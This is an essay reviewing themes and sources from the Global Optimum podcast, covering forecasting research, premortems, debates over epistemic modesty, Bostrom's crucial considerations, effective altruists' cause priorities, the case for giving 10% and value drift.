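The last case is the most awkward for Gambacorta, because he seems to rely on that paper in his first episode on value drift. He released the episode in March 2019, more than two years before the first retraction, so he could hardly have known. Anyone using the episode now should look for other evidence on how cheating affects people's values.

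### Foxes, hedgehogs and detailed futures

A finding can replicate perfectly and still have the wrong explanation. In the first part of "Explanations That Are Often Wrong", Gambacorta discusses a paper reporting that countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel Prizes per head. He cites Pierre Maurage and colleagues (2013), who found that IKEA stores per head predicted Nobel Prizes even better. Wealth probably explains both correlations.

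The same episode covers which style of thinking goes with successful prediction, citing Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each. Tetlock could then check whether events they had called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

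The average expert did roughly as well as someone guessing at random, and worse than simple statistical rules such as extending the recent trend. Specialists were hardly better than well-informed outsiders. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place forecasters on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, to "foxes", who combine many ideas and readily admit exceptions. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to build a convincing case for almost anything.

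This doesn't prove that thinking like a fox makes people more accurate. Part of the foxes' advantage came from avoiding extreme probabilities, and they didn't beat the best statistical models.

In the second part, Gambacorta asks how to evaluate futurism and how to think about the complexity of theories. He lists no source on futurism, but the "Linda problem" from his first bias episode is relevant. Most people who read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Detailed stories about the future are persuasive in the same way. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of happening as described.

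Even foxes make this mistake. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine possible futures in more detail, their probabilities often added up to well over 100%, and foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. Readers of futurism should probably count the steps in a scenario before judging how plausible it is.

Yudkowsky's essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, one of the episode's references, suggests also checking whether any future event could contradict a forecast. Its main example is vitalism, the old theory that a special force explains life. The theory ruled nothing out, so it would have fitted any observation equally well.

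### Imagining failure in advance

A year later, in Global Optimum's *How to Make Mistakes, Fail, and Give Up*, Gambacorta turned from other people's predictions to predictions about one's own projects. He covers tools including the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are listed, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

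A premortem works partly because raising doubts, which can seem disloyal in an ordinary meeting, is the task. The Muse's *The Powerful Premortem That You Won't Regret* recommends insisting that the project did fail, not that it might, because otherwise people hedge.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that people are 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened. The 1989 study behind this claim mainly measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were right. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other kinds of critique. That is useful if they were overconfident, as most people are about their plans. Still, a premortem takes under an hour, so even a small benefit would make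 it worth doing.

Gambacorta also argues that people should want to fail occasionally. He cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post on "Umeshisms", named after Aaronson's colleague Umesh Vazirani. The best known is that someone who has never missed a flight is spending too much time in airports. As in error management, when avoiding one mistake means making more of another, the best number of failures is usually above zero. This doesn't apply to failures people can't recover from.

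### Whether to believe oneself extraordinary

One question in the episode is whether people can ever have good reason to think they are exceptional and capable of exceptional achievements. The notes don't give Gambacorta's answer, but they cite Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which argues that people sometimes do.

Yudkowsky starts with markets, where people can make money by buying an obviously cheap share. Their buying pushes up the price, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find many bargains. But many institutions lack this kind of correction. Decision-makers may gain nothing by fixing a mistake, and those who could fix it may be unable to prove that they are right. An outsider can sometimes do better there. Yudkowsky says that before deferring to a system, one should ask whether anyone in it has both the power and the incentive to get things right.

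He gives two examples of his own. He believed that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, at great cost to the country, and considered himself vindicated when it loosened policy in 2013 and the economy improved. The second example is his partner's winter depression, which ordinary light boxes hadn't cured. He had found no study that tried using much more light, but he hung more than a hundred bright bulbs in their home, and this seemed to work.

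Yudkowsky argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should put little weight on their own reasoning when experts, or most people in their position, disagree. He thinks much of this modesty is really anxiety about claiming more status than one has. He thinks people who want to do something unusual should look at the details of the problem and at their own record, make many small bets, and see how often they win.

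Gregory Lewis, a doctor, defended modesty in an October 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that when two equally well-informed people disagree, neither should favour a view just because it is their own. Nearly everyone who wrongly thinks they have spotted an error by the experts also has an argument that seems good to them. Yudkowsky's examples are open to this objection. He picked them after the fact, and on Japan he sided with some economists against others, which is much easier than working out monetary policy alone.

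Lewis seems to have the stronger argument about what to believe. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who attempt some great project can do it, and that early successes are ten times as common among those who can. Someone with early successes still has only about a 1% chance of being able to do it. But Yudkowsky may be right about what to do, since a 1% chance of something valuable enough can justify an attempt, particularly if the first stage requires little commitment, as Soares's trial run at MIRI did.

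Gambacorta's example of a failure is Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky himself conceived to explain difficult subjects better, with pages suited to what each reader already knew. Its small team began with mathematics and later tried to turn it into a place for online debate, but it never attracted enough writers and readers. Alexei Andreev, who led much of the work, published a postmortem on 30 January 2018. LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* now uses it as the model of the genre, which it defines as a report of what people did and what happened, with an evaluation of their choices and thinking.

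Hindsight bias weakens postmortems. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, according to a review by Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs (2012) that Gambacorta also cites. Wikipedia must have looked at least as unlikely as Arbital to find writers, though Arbital's lack of them looks like an obvious danger now. A premortem written at the start would have shown what the team foresaw.

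Gambacorta also discusses judging a project by "how well it fails", which presumably means by what is left if it misses its goal. Arbital did fairly well by that standard. Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule and his pages on AI alignment stayed in use for years after the team gave up, and in 2025 LessWrong moved Arbital's content to its own site.

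## Choosing causes and staying committed to them

A project can reach its goal and still do harm if the goal was wrong. In "How to Learn Better" (1 October 2019), Gambacorta cites a talk about this danger, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at the time, and Cotton-Barratt wrote his paper on early AI there.

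### Arguments that reverse the plan

A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn a person's conclusion about what to do if they took it into account. Bostrom gives the analogy of a hiker who is carefully working out how much water to carry, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The amount of water no longer matters much, because the hiker may be walking the wrong way.

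Such considerations can follow one another, each reversing the conclusion drawn from the last. Bostrom's longest example is whether to give extra funding to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

| Consideration | Extra funding? |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Yes |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which would be an existential risk. | No |
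| Someone will develop it anyway, and it would be worse if irresponsible people did. | Yes |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | No |
| Nobody will prepare seriously until a big project starts, and a project that starts earlier will take longer. | Yes |
| Superintelligence could remove the risk from nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so it should come first. | No |
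| Opposing the funding would alienate the scientists who could add safeguards. | Don't oppose it; work with them |

AI comes in at the sixth step. Bostrom assumes that, unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop every useful technology that is possible, so humanity will have to face superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Humanity can only choose the order in which the technologies arrive, and a superintelligence that turned out well could deal with nanotechnology.

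Even so, Bostrom's best guess is that AI should come "a little bit slower than it's likely to do by default", with faster progress on how to control it. He would also prefer slower progress in computer hardware, because faster computers would leave less time to prepare and let people build AI with less understanding of what they were doing. He would like the leading project to be years ahead of the next one, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures.

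He draws some odd conclusions from this reasoning. For example, a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for Oxford's computer science department might be making the world worse in expectation, if the list's main effect is to speed up AI.

The obvious weakness is that you can't tell which step is the last. Bostrom acknowledges this, and advises people to change their estimates by less than a new argument seems to justify. Suppose that each undiscovered consideration has a 30% chance of turning a project from good to equally bad. One of them cuts the project's expected value to 40% of what it seemed, and two cut it to 16%. He also recommends avoiding irrevocable steps and looking for goals that seem good on most assumptions, such as international peace. He counts the growth of effective altruism among these goals, though he was speaking at an effective altruism conference.

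### Who puts AI first

Few people choose a cause by working through a chain of reasoning like Bostrom's. In the second episode on the personality of effective altruists (20 August 2019), Gambacorta asks why gender predicts which causes they prefer. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, the latest at the time, global poverty was the most common top priority for both men and women. But 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women put AI risk first, while 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women put climate change first.

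The episode notes don't give Gambacorta's explanation, but the episode's other topics suggest some possible reasons. One is that women score higher on average on empathy questionnaires, and someone moved by the suffering of particular people may prefer to help the poor. Empathy would explain a preference for global poverty better than one for climate change, which is about as abstract as AI risk. Another possible reason is that more men study and work in technology, where they are more likely to encounter arguments about AI and to see a job for themselves in the field.

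A third possibility is that men and women come to the movement by different routes. Members of LessWrong, the largely male forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, were more likely to put AI first. But this can't fully explain the gender difference, since Rethink Priorities still found one after adjusting for membership of such groups. Its models explained no more than 17% of the variation in people's choices. Pew Research Center has found that American women are more concerned about AI than American men, so it also seems unlikely that women in the movement are simply less worried about it.

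Later surveys suggest that gender matters less than involvement in the movement. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, among more engaged respondents, men and women gave equal support to longtermist causes, those aimed mainly at the long-term future. The latest survey, from 2024, had about 1,850 respondents. According to Siobhan Ballan's summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, women and non-binary people still rated climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did, but these differences were small compared with those between more and less engaged people. About 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority, up from fewer than half in 2018 and level with global health and poverty.

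People may come to favour AI as they learn more about effective altruism. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* gives this some support: 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and most of those who changed had moved towards the long-term future. But people who care little about AI may also lose interest in a movement that talks about it more and more, in which case the engaged members would favour AI even if nobody had changed their mind.

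The surveys can't easily separate these explanations, because respondents choose to take part. People who have left mostly don't answer, and those who read the movement's forums and newsletters are more likely to see the invitation. Between 2018 and 2019 climate change overtook AI risk as a top priority, and Rethink Charity couldn't tell whether members had changed their minds, new people had joined or a different mix of people had answered, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve.

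Ballan also reports a result from 2024 that people who thought effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts tended to give AI risk a lower priority. This is related to the argument between Yudkowsky and Lewis about modesty.

### The argument for giving 10%

In "How Altruistic Should You Be?" (3 September 2019), Gambacorta asks how much a person should give, whatever the cause. Here he does take a position. The notes on *Global Optimum*'s own site (2019) promise to explain why giving away 10% of one's income "is not too demanding" for middle-class people in affluent countries. His main source is "Giving Isn't Demanding" (2018), by the philosophers William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord. Their case can be set out in four steps:

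1. Well-chosen donations prevent very bad things, such as early deaths from cheaply preventable diseases.
2. People ought to prevent very bad things when they can do so at little cost to themselves.
3. Giving away 10% of their income would cost most middle-class people in rich countries little.
4. So most of them ought to give at least 10%.

The second step comes from Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will get muddy clothes. Singer himself goes much further and thinks people should keep giving until another gift would mean sacrificing something as important as the harm it prevents, which could leave them nearly as poor as the people they help. MacAskill and his colleagues rely on what they call a "very weak" principle of sacrifice, which only has to hold in the easy cases.

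The third step relies on research about money and happiness. Life satisfaction seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Losing 10% of income is like losing log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 of a doubling. If halving someone's income would lower their satisfaction by half a point on a ten-point scale, a 10% cut would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. If someone earning $50,000 splits $5,000 equally among five people who each live on $1,000 a year, all five incomes double, and the total gain in satisfaction is about 33 times the giver's loss.

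Giving might make the giver happier. In an experiment that Gambacorta cites, Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton (2008) gave 46 people $5 or $20 to spend by the end of the day. Those told to spend it on others were happier that evening than those told to spend it on themselves. In 2020, Aknin and colleagues ran a much larger replication, in which the effect was smaller and did not appear in every experiment. Spending a windfall of $20 is also very different from giving up a tenth of one's salary every year.

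The most serious objection is that the second step also supports giving more than 10%. Someone who has given 10% is almost as well off as before, and giving another 10% would be only a slightly greater sacrifice. Repeating the argument leads back towards Singer's conclusion. Rejecting the second step avoids this, but also removes the reason to give the first 10%. MacAskill and his colleagues can reply that past sacrifices count, so people who have given a lot owe less. That seems right, but it doesn't establish where the limit is.

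Scott Alexander's essay "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable", also in the references, has a more practical answer. Nobody is morally perfect, and if people hear that they must give everything, most will feel guilty and give nothing. A conventional figure such as 10% gives them an achievable goal. This is a good reason to promote the figure, but it doesn't prove that anyone has a duty to meet it. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill helped found, asks people to pledge 10%, and according to Clearer Thinking it has reached 10,000 pledgers.

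Gambacorta also wants listeners to consider moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is right. He cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers (2014) in which 26% of philosophers favoured deontology (an ethics of duties and rights), 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, while the rest chose something else. With experts this divided, it is hard to justify being sure of one theory.

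This uncertainty seems to favour giving. Keeping the money is seriously wrong if there is a duty to give, while giving it away is permissible and probably admirable even if there isn't. So even someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance of such a duty has a reason to give. But the same reasoning can lead to extreme conclusions, because a 20% chance that Singer is right is also a reason to give away nearly everything.

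Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and then doing what the delegates would agree on. With 20% of the seats, Singer's delegates couldn't impose their whole programme, but they might well secure 10% of the person's income, since most of the others would have no strong objection. Bostrom offers the parliament only as a metaphor, and its decisions depend on bargaining rules that nobody has settled. He also suggests that someone who is partly selfish, and whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing itself, should perhaps give more weight to their selfish side until the reasoning settles down.

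### How many people drift away

Anyone who plans to give or work for decades also has to consider whether they will still want to. Gambacorta made two episodes on "Value Drift & How to Not Be Evil", released on 26 March and 9 April 2019. He uses "value drift" for any change in a person's values. In the second episode, he cites Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift*, which uses the term only for a loss of motivation to do altruistic things. By Savoie's definition, someone who moves their donations from AI safety to malaria nets hasn't drifted.

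Savoie, who had worked for several effective altruist organisations, looked at 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, such as by taking a pledge or running a group. He sorted them by how large a part altruism played in their lives, into groups labelled by donations of about 50% and 10%, and checked where they were after about five years.

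| Level of commitment | People | Still at that level | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 16 | 9 (56%) | 11% |
| About 10% | 22 | 8 (36%) | 18% |

The more committed group seems to have lasted better, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 33% to 77% for the first group and 20% to 57% for the second. The sample also consists of one man's contacts, and he judged their commitment himself. He left out people he hadn't kept in touch with, who were probably more likely to have lost interest, so the true losses may be higher.

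Still, even rough figures matter for long plans. Savoie's example is someone who spends eight years building career capital (skills, credentials, contacts and savings) before taking an altruistic job. At the rates in the table, someone from the first group would have about a 40% chance of still being as committed after eight years, and someone from the second about 20%. The delay would have to make them 2.5 or 5 times as effective, respectively, to make up for this risk if those who drifted did no good. Some would do some good, so this overstates the loss, but the risk of drifting is a further disadvantage of delaying direct work for a doctorate.

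People probably underestimate this risk. In both episodes, Gambacorta cites a 2013 paper by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who asked more than 19,000 adults how much they had changed in the past ten years or expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older said they had. Some of the gap may come from people exaggerating how different they used to be.

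### Safeguards, and whether to want them

*Global Optimum*'s notes mention nudges and commitment devices as protection against drift. A nudge makes the preferred choice easier without ruling out the others. One reference is a study of moving healthier food to a checkout counter, and an altruist could similarly schedule automatic donations for payday. A commitment device makes it difficult or impossible to back out. Savoie's example is a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity, whereas savings meant for charity can still be spent on something else, such as a kitchen.

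Gambacorta also suggests that doing a little good now might lead to doing more later. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked California householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks earlier. Later studies of this "foot-in-the-door" effect have usually found it much weaker. None of this research followed altruists for years, so the safeguards are plausible but unproven.

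Gambacorta also asks whether people should want such safeguards. In May 2019 a student writing an undergraduate thesis on value drift raised the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum, citing the podcast for the broad definition and Savoie for the narrow one. The student thought drift in the narrow sense was almost certainly bad on balance, but wasn't sure about the broad sense. One person replied that their way of life had drifted more than their values. That distinction matters because someone who has had children and stopped volunteering may need a different role more than new arguments.

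Those who worry about drift can point out that people often change for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a new salary or new friends. Others can answer that a person who had fixed their values at 20 would have kept their mistakes too. Many of the people who changed causes in the 2019 survey presumably thought they had learned something.

As an example of values improving, Gambacorta's first episode cites the rise in Americans' approval of marriages between black and white people, from 4% in 1958 to 87% in 2013. But part of that change came from younger generations replacing older ones, so it is weaker evidence that an individual should expect to get wiser.

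A sensible test is whether the earlier self would accept the reason for the change. Most people would want to know if another charity saved more lives, but few would accept "I got used to the money" as a reason. A donor-advised fund fits this test fairly well because it commits the money to charity but leaves the choice of charity open, while a promise to support one cause for life rules out switching even for a good reason.

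### When to distrust a moral argument

Drift can also end in serious wrongdoing. Gambacorta's first episode on the subject covers how small transgressions lead to large ones. It cites an article by the secretary of Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. She recalled Madoff saying that a thief starts with a small sum, gets comfortable and soon finds that it has snowballed.

Gambacorta cites experiments by David Welsh and colleagues (2015) in which people could cheat for money over several rounds. People cheated more in the last round when the reward for cheating had risen gradually than when it had jumped, seemingly because they compared each step with the one before and so found it easier to excuse. The experiments were short and involved small sums, unlike Madoff's fraud. Gino was not an author of the 2015 study, but she co-authored the other main source, a 2011 paper on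 cheating, which is hard to rely on after the findings against her.

In the second part of "Social Status: The Key to the Matrix" (26 November 2019), Gambacorta asks when people should distrust their own moral reasoning. His references include Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Ethical Injunctions". An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something, such as murdering an innocent person, even when it seems to be the right thing to do. Yudkowsky argues that someone who thinks they have found an exception is far more likely to be wrong than right. He thinks human minds evolved to find noble reasons for seizing power and other advantages, which is a special case of the self-deception that Kurzban describes.

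Suppose that breaking a serious moral rule for the greater good is right in one case out of 100. People recognise 90% of the real exceptions, but they also talk themselves into 10% of the false ones. When someone feels sure that they have found an exception, the chance that they are right is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

High status probably makes the problem worse. In "High Status and Stupidity: Why?", another of the episode's references, Yudkowsky considers the idea that prominent people find it harder to change their public positions without losing face. The episode's best data on status come from George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2015), who found that Fields Medal winners published less after the prize than similarly brilliant mathematicians who hadn't won. This was partly because the winners had started exploring unfamiliar subjects, so the medal may have made them less productive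 without making them less creative.

Injunctions will sometimes forbid the right act, such as lying to a murderer about where a victim is hiding. They also seem to conflict with Bostrom's advice to look for arguments that overturn one's plans. In practice, people can follow both. They can reasonably let an argument about nanotechnology change where they donate, and they should still suspect an argument that concludes they should commit fraud.

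The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 gave effective altruists reason to think about this again. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. People still disagree about whether he thought he was taking customers' money for the greater good or used altruism mainly as cover. A firm rule against stealing might have helped in the first case, but probably not in the second.
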